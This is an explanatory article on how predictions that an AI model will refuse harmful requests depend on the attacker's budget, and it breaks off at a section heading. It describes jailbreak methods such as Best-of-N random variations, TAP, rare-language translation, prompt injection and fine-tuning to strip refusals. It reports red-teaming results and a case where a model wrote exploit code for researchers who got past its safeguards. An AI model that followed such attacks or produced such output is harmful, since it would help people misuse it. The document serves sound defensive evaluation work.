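# Fixing attacker effort in advance when predicting that an AI model's safe behaviour will hold

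## Why a prediction of safe behaviour must name the attacker

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Many also add filters, which are smaller programs that read the conversation and block what looks dangerous. People try to get past both the training and the filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers try to find jailbreaks before criminals do. This work is called red-teaming, which means making a system fail, with authorisation, to expose its weaknesses.

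A developer, regulator or forecaster may want to predict that a model will refuse harmful requests, stay honest or keep to its rules, and to check the prediction later. Whether the prediction holds depends on how hard someone tries to make the model misbehave. An attacker specification lists everything an attacker may spend, know, access and change in a test, and a budget is the limit on one resource in it, such as hours or money. A break is a failure of the predicted behaviour that meets a criterion written down beforehand.

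Suppose a forecaster writes in January, "The next model will refuse requests for weapons help." The model comes out in June, and a team of experts gets weapons help from it after 40 hours of work. A critic will think the forecast was wrong, because the model did not refuse. The forecaster can reply that the forecast was about the people who actually use the model, hardly any of whom will put in a week of skilled labour. Both readings are fair because the forecast does not name an attacker, so each party can choose one after seeing the result.

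Writing down a limit on the hours of expert work in January would have removed the choice. A prediction of no break within 10 hours would have held, because the first 10 hours passed without one, but a prediction of no break within 100 hours would have failed. The same problem arises if the experts find nothing in 40 hours. Without a limit set in advance, the forecaster can claim success and the critic can object that 40 hours was too little. If the limit was 10 hours, the prediction has held. If it was 100, the result is still undecided and the team has 60 hours left.

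Something similar happened in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all requests in a category. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic cut off every user because it could not check nationality in real time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and in one case had written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic called the finding narrow and reported that weaker models could do the same work. Before the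 government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the incident being seen as minor. But Anthropic did not deny that the researchers had got something out of the model that its filters should have blocked. It disagreed with the government about whether the result was serious enough to count. Anthropic's position predated the dispute, because it had written at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks. The government, however, did not have to use Anthropic's standard, and Anthropic itself concluded that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

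### Three claims in one sentence

"The model will refuse" can mean that no break exists, that nobody will find one within a budget B, or that ordinary users will not encounter one. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence that refutes one often does not refute the others.

A single successful attack, whether it took 40 hours or 40,000, refutes the claim that no attack can break a model's safe behaviour. No test can confirm the claim, because testers try a finite number of inputs and users can always type something else. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about what a system with finitely many rules can prove. The argument does not show how to find that prompt or how much effort finding it would take.

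Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, said in a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. One took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. A prediction that no break exists would be wrong for both models, even though the second is plainly harder to attack. Similarly, Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security vendor 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5, though the suspension cut the last test short. A forecaster who predicts that no break exists is therefore almost certain to be wrong, and the failed prediction won't show whether safeguards are improving.

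The claim about a budget can reflect such progress. It is also closer to what defenders want. Vassilev told NIST, the US standards institute where he works, that the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. A break refutes the claim only if the attacker stayed within the limits it specifies. A clean test confirms a prediction about that test alone, such as "the team hired in June will not find a break in 100 hours." If the prediction covers every attacker with 100 hours, a clean test is only evidence for it, since the next team may have better ideas or better luck.

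In July 2026, for example, the nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had run 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that finding one in either of those would cost more than $14,200. The result for these two models is censored, meaning that the test ended without a break and shows only that a break takes more effort than was spent. The announcement leads by saying that the two models "did not fail once", which a hurried reader could take to mean that they cannot fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result because the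 jailbreak was a different attack from the ones FAR.AI tried.

A record of ordinary use would refute the claim about ordinary users if it showed breaks more often than the forecaster allowed. Forty hours of expert work has no bearing on that claim. Good behaviour in everyday use also shows little about behaviour under attack. The benchmark organisation MLCommons compared 39 models' resistance to jailbreaks with their ordinary safety ratings, and every one did worse under attack. However, a person with no skill can paste in a published jailbreak, so a prediction about ordinary users has to specify whether that counts as ordinary use.

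### What an attacker specification contains

Attacks do not always arrive in the user's own message. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, in order to turn it against its user's wishes. Other attackers alter the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data; it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and attackers can use it to remove the refusals. A specification has to cover all of these routes or rule some of them out. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, UK AISI advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and to include the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they make. For a prediction that somebody will score, the entries are these:

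- Attempts: how many responses the attacker may draw from the tested model, each response counting as one attempt.
- Turns: how many messages the attacker may send within a single conversation.
- Hours and skill: how long people may work on the attack, and what they know about language models and about the subject of the requests.
- Computing power and money: what the attacker may spend on hardware, on other models that help write attacks and on fees for using the tested model.
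- Knowledge of the defence: how much the attacker knows about the filters and training that stand in the way.
- Freedom to adapt: whether the attacker must use a static attack, fixed before the test, or may mount an adaptive one, designed or revised in the light of the particular defence and its responses.
- Access to weights: whether the attacker can only send inputs, or can also read the weights or change them.
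- Exposure to account bans: whether the provider watches the attacker's account and may close it partway through.
- Success criterion: what counts as a break, in words that a stranger could apply.

Some of these details look minor but can reverse a result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims against the two models. Static disguises of the request failed almost every time, while adaptive attacks accounted for most of the breaks. A forecaster who had predicted that Fable 5 would withstand "automated jailbreaks" could cite the failure of the static disguises, and a critic could cite the success of the adaptive attacks. Account bans matter because Anthropic counts monitoring, and shutting down attackers it detects, among Fable 5's defences. A tester whose account is safe from closure therefore faces a weaker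 defence than a criminal would.

The success criterion needs to be defined as carefully as the budgets, because even a common term like "universal" is used in different ways. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The think tank CNAS (2026) requires the same added text to work across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains, but sets no fraction. Davies means a recipe that gets a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. The same jailbreak could pass one of these tests and fail another.

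The entries can't be combined into a single figure for effort, because there is no fixed way to convert one into another. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight without a new idea among them, while an expert may need only a handful after a day of thought. Access to weights is hardly a quantity at all. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attempts to train a copy of a model on its answers, counts queries separately from distinct prompts and describes the attacker's view of the system in words. It does not count the attacker's own computing as effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives attackers large computing resources throughout, because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. A successful attack under those conditions shows that the defence can be broken, but not what an attacker with one laptop could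 do.

Money seems the best candidate for a common unit of attacker effort, but a dollar figure depends on a description of the attacker and cannot replace it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, calculates its dollar figures for an attacker on a budget who works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks one at a time. It gives separate costs for an attacker who skips the cheap preliminary screening and runs the full test on every candidate. Keeping the other parts of a test the same does not make up for leaving effort out. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that studies can use the same requests and the same standard of success while each attack method keeps its own search settings, and so its own budget.

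Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks adds four scores into one level, which helps a team decide what to fix first. But on such a scale, a public jailbreak that takes great skill to use can get the same level as one that anybody could use but only its discoverer knows about. A forecaster predicting what a novice will manage next month needs to tell these two apart.

### The general form

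With the attacker specified, the prediction becomes a probability:

P(at least one break | M, R, A, J)

Here M is the model together with its filters and settings, R the set of requests the attacker tries to get answered, A the attacker specification, and J the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a break. The vertical bar means "given". This approach follows *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which defines a threat model by its success criteria, the distribution of the attacker's goals and the conditions of the attack. The paper is about the attack success rate, the share of test requests that an attack breaks, and treats a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That rate differs from the probability of at least one break. If an attack breaks 2 requests out of 200, the success rate is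 1%, but at least one break has already happened. A forecaster who considers two such answers unimportant should define a break as something larger, such as a universal jailbreak.

If a prediction leaves out any of the four conditions, it can again be read in two ways. M has to identify a version, since Fable 5 with its new filter is a different target from the Fable 5 of early June. R matters because safeguards are stronger on some subjects than others. Davies's team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A request set can also include requests that aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a well-known study and judged that answering them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. The number of attempts in A can by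 itself determine whether the prediction holds, since a request with a 1% chance of a break on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of at least one break within 392 attempts.

The judge is the easiest condition to forget. Let α be the true share of responses that are breaks. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the share a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the fraction of real breaks that the judge catches and FPR the fraction of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two. For a prediction of no breaks the consequence is harsher. Set α to zero and the formula leaves FPR: a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will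 report about ten breaks in a thousand responses from a model that never failed.

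## How the chance of a break grows with the number of attempts

Attempts are the easiest budget to count, and they have the simplest mathematics. Suppose an attacker sends the same harmful request again and again, each time in a new conversation, and every attempt has the same probability p of producing a break, however the earlier ones went. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker has at least one break, so

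P(at least one break in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a chance p of 1% of breaking a request, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of a break, almost ten times the chance from one attempt. A hundred attempts give 63% rather than 100%, because some successes come after the request has already broken. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that the request has not yet broken by 1 − p. That chance therefore decays exponentially, and a request with any fixed chance of breaking above zero will almost certainly break after enough attempts.

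### Testing the formula on published figures

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe it and report its test results. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results on a prompt-injection benchmark, measured by ASR@k, the rate at which attacks succeed at least once within k attempts. The rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63.0% at 100.

If every scenario had a 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, the formula would give 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The figure for 10 attempts is a little high, but the figure for 100 is badly wrong. It predicts that fewer than 1 in 100 scenarios would remain unbroken, when 37 in 100 did.

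The formula works for a single scenario but fails for the 4.7% figure, which is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty. Suppose one scenario breaks on half of all attempts and another never breaks. Their average rate is 25%, which the formula turns into a 94% success rate after ten attempts. The true ASR@10 is about 50%, because the first scenario will almost certainly have broken by then and the second never will. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn against the same mistake in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

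A similar division comes close to the Opus 4.5 figures. If 61% of the scenarios broke on 7.7% of attempts and the other 39% never broke, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 61%. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that unequal difficulty is enough to explain the gap.

The single-attempt success rate only loosely constrains the rate over many attempts. If attempts are independent and the average single-attempt rate is p, ASR@k (the success rate within k attempts) can lie anywhere between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. It equals p if some scenarios always break and the rest never do, and it reaches the upper limit if all scenarios are equally hard. For Opus 4.5, with a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the range at 100 attempts is 4.7% to 99%.

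Attempts may also not be independent. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the same input gets more or less the same response every time, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker. *Fair ASR* uses this setting to test some attacks that consist of a short list of fixed templates. An attack with eight templates has nothing new to try after eight attempts, so its ASR@100 equals its ASR@8. An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are better than earlier ones.

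### From exponential curves to a power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested a program that sends random variations of a request until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain words. The program got harmful answers to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it reached 89% within 10,000 attempts and 50% in a 100-attempt run that cost $9. Much of this success was luck, since a successful variation worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again.

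These 2024 percentages are out of date. In 2026, *Fair ASR* ran Best-of-N against more recent models with 20 attempts per request, and it broke 7% of requests on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The requests, the judge and the budget all differ from those of 2024, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much models have improved. A different attack in the same comparison broke 85% of requests on GPT-5, so the low figures for Best-of-N don't show that 20 attempts are harmless.

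The shape of the 2024 curves has lasted better than their height. Hughes and colleagues found that for most models

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law. Once most requests have broken, −log(ASR@N) is close to the share still unbroken, so the law means that every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by about the same factor. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve it. An exponential curve falls much faster, because there each single attempt cuts the unbroken share by a constant factor.

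Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this was puzzling, because each request should follow the exponential formula if the attempts are independent. Their title refers to an earlier paper, "Large Language Monkeys", which had found the same pattern when models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data from both studies and confirmed that each problem and each request does follow the exponential formula, so the power law appears only in the average.

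Suppose 99 scenarios fall into three equal groups, which break on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts. The attacker's average success rate is 3.7% after one attempt, 25% after 10, 58% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. Most of the easy group has broken before many of the middle group do, and only about 10% of the hardest group has broken after 100 attempts. The average rises slowly because the steep rises in the three groups are staggered.

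The general result concerns the requests that almost never break. After k attempts, nearly every request with a success probability well above 1/k has broken, and nearly every one with a probability well below 1/k has held. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests whose probability lies below 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b−1), then for large k

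−log(ASR@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial that is simply a constant here. They also proved, under mild conditions, that a power law requires such a density. A small b means that many requests are very hard to break, and the curve climbs slowly. One model in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law, and its success rate rose faster. The attack broke every request on that model within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average down.

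Unequal difficulty has opposite effects on two kinds of prediction. A prediction of the success rate after many attempts depends on the hardest scenarios, because the easy ones have already broken, whereas a prediction that nothing will break depends on the easiest. In the example of 99 scenarios, the single-attempt success rate is only 3.7%, but an attacker who tries each scenario once has a 98% chance of at least one break.

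### Predicting large budgets from small samples

Testing 159 requests 10,000 times each takes up to 1.59 million responses. If the curve has a known shape, a tester can measure its beginning and calculate the rest. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts for text, and at 7,200 for images and audio. Their predictions missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, which made those models look safer than they were.

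Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the spread of difficulties. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A tester makes n attempts on every request, counts the breaks on each, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For a large budget N, the model then gives

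ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

so α plays the part of the exponent b. In practice Feng and colleagues prefer a version that starts from the success rate already measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

Suppose that 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. Moving to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.3, or about half. That leaves about 20% unbroken, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 80%.

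Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into the attempts formula, had an average error of 12.04 points because it gives a request with no breaks in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever breaking. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, with a prediction of 82.5% against a true figure of 88.6%.

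The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In one case the attack took 484 attempts per request to reach 95%, and SABER had predicted 466 from 200 attempts. In another the true number was 320 and the prediction was 381. Errors of this size would matter little to a forecaster choosing between budgets of 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Anyone predicting that no break will occur needs to know about the worst input, which an average can hide. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst input will be. They wrote many different queries intended to get a model to explain how to make dangerous substances, and measured the probability that each would produce a particular harmful output. They could mostly calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words,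 without waiting for the output to appear. A query can therefore show a measurable risk of, say, one in a million even though nobody has ever seen it succeed.

Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the riskiest queries in the sample. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This lets them use the scores that one query in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed to estimate the score that one in 100,000 exceeds.

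Researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest success probability of any query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they predicted 90,000 queries from 900. A factor of ten is a wide margin, equal to the difference between a worst query that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 100, and some forecasts missed by much more. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

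### Where extrapolation fails

All these methods assume that the unmeasured part of the curve can be predicted from the measured part. The Opus 4.5 figures show how that assumption can fail. The table compares these figures with three simple models, each chosen to match the single-attempt rate of 4.7%.

| Attempts | Published for Opus 4.5 | All scenarios equally hard | Smooth spread (Beta, α = 1, β = 20.3) | 39% never break, the rest break on 7.7% of attempts |
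|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 83% | 61% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 98% | 61% |

The smooth spread fits well at 1 and 10 attempts but predicts 83% at 100, which is 20 percentage points too high. SABER uses the number of breaks on every scenario and usually starts from more than 10 attempts, so this is not a fair test of it. Still, a curve can fit two points well without determining the next one. The uncertainty grows again at 1,000 attempts, where the model with unbreakable scenarios stays at 61% and a power law drawn through the published figures at 10 and 100 attempts reaches 79%.

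*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found this problem when it applied SABER's formula to real data. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, while many others never broke in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution could not represent both clusters. It also gives no weight to a break probability of exactly zero, so the study had to add a separate group for requests that never break.

A tester cannot tell from 100 failed attempts whether a request is unbreakable. A request that breaks on 0.5% of attempts has a 61% chance of not breaking in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of breaking at least once in 1,000.

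Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve at large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adding a prompt injection can change the growth of the success rate from slow and polynomial to exponential. A forecast based on the slow growth would then greatly underestimate the success rate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both that the law changes and that the success rate follows a clean power law to begin with. It attributes the apparent switch to the limited size of the datasets. Once the budget is large enough to give a real chance of breaking the hardest request in a finite set, no harder requests remain to slow the growth of the average. On either account, a forecaster who extends a straight line far beyond the data may overestimate the model's safety.

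A more basic limit is that the attack may change. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same source and excluded attackers who adapt to the model. Feng and colleagues say that their fitted α and β are specific to one attack, one model, one judge and one set of requests. An extrapolation from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore predicts what the same attack would achieve with more attempts, not what an attacker would achieve by switching to a better method for the other 900.

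### How the chosen number reverses a result

Even without extrapolation, the number of attempts a prediction specifies can decide whether the prediction holds. *Fair ASR* compared eleven attacks under equal budgets and counted refusals and warm-up responses as attempts. One of the attacks, TAP, uses a second language model to write prompts and improve them based on the responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP broke 60.5% of requests within 5 attempts and Best-of-N broke 43.5%. Within 100 attempts, Best-of-N had overtaken TAP, with 96.0% against 91.5%.

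A forecaster who predicted that Best-of-N would break fewer than half of the requests, or that TAP was the stronger attack, would have been right at 5 attempts and badly wrong at 100. Which attack is stronger also depends on the model. On GPT-4o, TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 attempts.

Attacks change rank as the number of attempts grows because they generate prompts differently. TAP constructs each prompt carefully, so its early attempts are good, but its later ones often refine ideas that have already failed. Best-of-N's individual attempts are poor, but it keeps producing new ones. Feng and colleagues saw the same change in ranking on GPT-4.1 mini, where random variations did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but were ahead by the 15th.

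Agreeing on a number of attempts stops one party from quoting a result at 5 attempts and the other from answering with a result at 100. Attackers given the same number of attempts can still differ in other ways. TAP, unlike Best-of-N, needs a second model, and a count of attempts leaves out the computing power that model uses.

### How errors by the judge accumulate

The formula for attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose again that the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and that these mistakes are independent. If the tested model always refuses, the chance that the judge reports at least one break in k responses to a request is 1 − 0.99^k. Nguyen and colleagues calculate this as 39.5% for 50 responses. With 100 responses per request, a model that never failed would appear to break on about 63% of requests.

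To keep the share of wrongly marked requests below 5% at 100 attempts, the judge can misjudge at most about one harmless response in 2,000. At 10,000 attempts, the limit is about one in 200,000. A judge that does very well in tests on single responses can therefore be useless when there are many attempts. In practice the mistakes will not be independent, because a judge tends to get particular kinds of response wrong. The mistakes are then concentrated in some requests, so the share of wrongly marked requests is lower than the formula gives.

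Hughes and colleagues read every response that their automatic judge had flagged and removed the false alarms. However, their program had stopped working on each request as soon as the judge flagged a response, so a false alarm could end the search before a real break occurred. After the manual check, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large budgets, which the researchers warn wrongly suggests a limit to the attack.

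Judges can also disagree because they measure different things. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. One attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that counts any answer without the usual phrases of refusal as a success, 62.7% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of the eight under the phrase-matching judge and last under the language model.

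Much of this difference comes from responses that neither refuse nor help. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. One judge would score a prediction that "the attack will succeed on fewer than 10% of requests" as a clear failure, and another would score it as a clear success.

Repetition makes the choice of judge matter even more. The same researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in plain words, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The phrase-matching judge counted breaks on all 50 requests, the classifier on 80% and the language model on 50%. An informal reading by hand found breaks on about 42%. So repetition alone got harmful answers from a model that had seemed to refuse these requests, but more than half of the breaks counted by the phrase-matching judge were probably false positives.

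### What developers report

A forecaster needs to know how many attempts a developer's published figure will cover, because the same model can look safe at one attempt and weak at 100. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports results at enough attempt counts to plot a curve. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also separates results by setting. When the model was writing code, no prompt injection succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When it was operating a computer through the screen and could reason at length before acting, attacks without extra safeguards in place succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. With the safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%.

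Someone could defend the prediction that "Opus 4.6 will resist prompt injection" with the zero for coding or dispute it with the 78.6%. The computer-use figures also depart from the simple formula in the same way as those for Opus 4.5. At a uniform 17.8% chance per attempt, attacks would have succeeded in practically every scenario long before the 200th attempt.

The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives rates at 1 and 15 attempts. Its rate at 15 is not directly comparable with Opus 4.5's rates of 33.6% at 10 attempts and 63.0% at 100, because the numbers of attempts differ. Interpolating between those two rates puts Opus 4.5 at roughly 40% after 15 attempts. Comparing Opus 5 with that estimate would be fair only if the scenarios, attacks and judge were the same, and these benchmarks differ. A better score on a new benchmark may reflect a stronger model or weaker attacks.

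Other developers often publish a single score for a test, without showing how the result changes with the number of attempts. Suppose a model withstood 99% of attacks at one attempt each. If attempts are independent, the attacker's success rate after 100 attempts could be anything from 1% to 63%, depending on how much the attacks vary in difficulty. If the developer does not state the number of attempts, a reader can't calculate that range. A forecaster who wants to judge a prediction by a developer's future score should therefore name the benchmark and the number of attempts in advance, and say what happens if the developer reports something else.

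### What zero breaks can bound

Sometimes every attempt fails. A report from June 2026 counts 6,000 attempts, all of them failures. It is tempting to read this as a success rate of zero, but a small rate would often produce the same record. The standard approach is to ask how high p could be before such a run of failures became implausible. If implausible means a chance below 5%, the limit is the p for which

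(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n this is close to 3/n. With 6,000 failures the upper bound is 0.05%, or one break in 2,000 attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* applies the same reasoning to a part of its results where no attack succeeded. Resampling the data, a common way to calculate uncertainty, gave a range from zero to zero there, because there was no success to resample. The exact upper bound was 3.6%.

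A bound of 0.05% per attempt is reassuring only if the attacker has a small budget. At that rate, 100 further attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing a break, and 6,000 would have a 95% chance. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out that a second run of the same length would produce a break.

The bound also treats the 6,000 attempts as independent draws from the attacks that matter. If they were really 60 ideas with 100 small variations each, and the variations made no difference, the tester has only 60 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of ideas that would work is then about 5%, a hundred times higher. If the attempts were instead spread evenly over 60 different requests, each request was tried only 100 times, and the upper bound for each is about 3%. Testers therefore need to report who made the failed attempts and how different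 they were, along with the number.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, treat this as a problem in survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They study how many responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. If a prompt has produced no unsafe response by the end of the test, that number is censored, meaning it is known only to be at least the number of responses sampled. Their method estimates a lower bound on the number for each prompt, which distinguishes a prompt with no unsafe response in 100 from one with none in 6,000.

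## Hours of human red-teaming

People who attack a model by hand spend much of their time reading its answers and thinking about what to try next. A count of attempts misses that work, so developers often report effort in hours. Anthropic did so in a series of tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates examples from the list, and Anthropic trains the filters on them.

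Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype filter without finding a universal jailbreak, and a public demonstration soon afterwards produced one in about 3,700 hours. Both results could easily have come from filters that were equally hard to break, even though one sounds like a success and the other like a failure.

### The prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested the prototype filters through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Over two months, they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. A universal jailbreak had to work on all ten.

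A language model judged the answers using a checklist for each question, drawn up from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's answers usually did. Participants submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid a total of $95,000, including rewards for partial successes.

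One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged the answer. They attributed this to the surrounding software and did not count it against the filters. That is reasonable for a prediction about the filters alone, but it would count as a break in a prediction about the whole system, since a criminal could have used the same error. A forecaster therefore has to say whether M, the system under test, includes the software that connects its parts.

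The prototype was also unusually strict, refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website because the researchers had put robustness ahead of usefulness. A filter this strict is harder to get past, and Anthropic could hardly have offered it to customers.

### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours instead of timing them. They divided the programme into blocks of equal length and counted a person as active for the whole of any block in which they sent at least one query. The result depends heavily on the length of the block. Someone who sends queries at 10:02, 10:06 and 11:40 would be counted as working for an hour with half-hour blocks, because the queries fall in two of them, but for only 15 minutes with five-minute blocks, because they fall in three.

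The researchers chose the length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Each respondent received $50, regardless of the hours reported. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). "Over 3,000 hours" is therefore the low end of the estimate, although Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all of these figures too high. Averaged over 183 people, 3,000 hours is about 16 hours each, and 4,720 is about 26.

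### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. The challenge was a game with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It called another's borderline because that person had to feed parts of the last answer to the model and adjust the jailbreak considerably for some other questions. The other two got all the answers with jailbreaks that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

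Prizes may have affected the timing. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total. People may work differently for a prize than out of curiosity, so the same 3,700 hours might have produced a different result without the money.

### How the automatic grader helped the attackers

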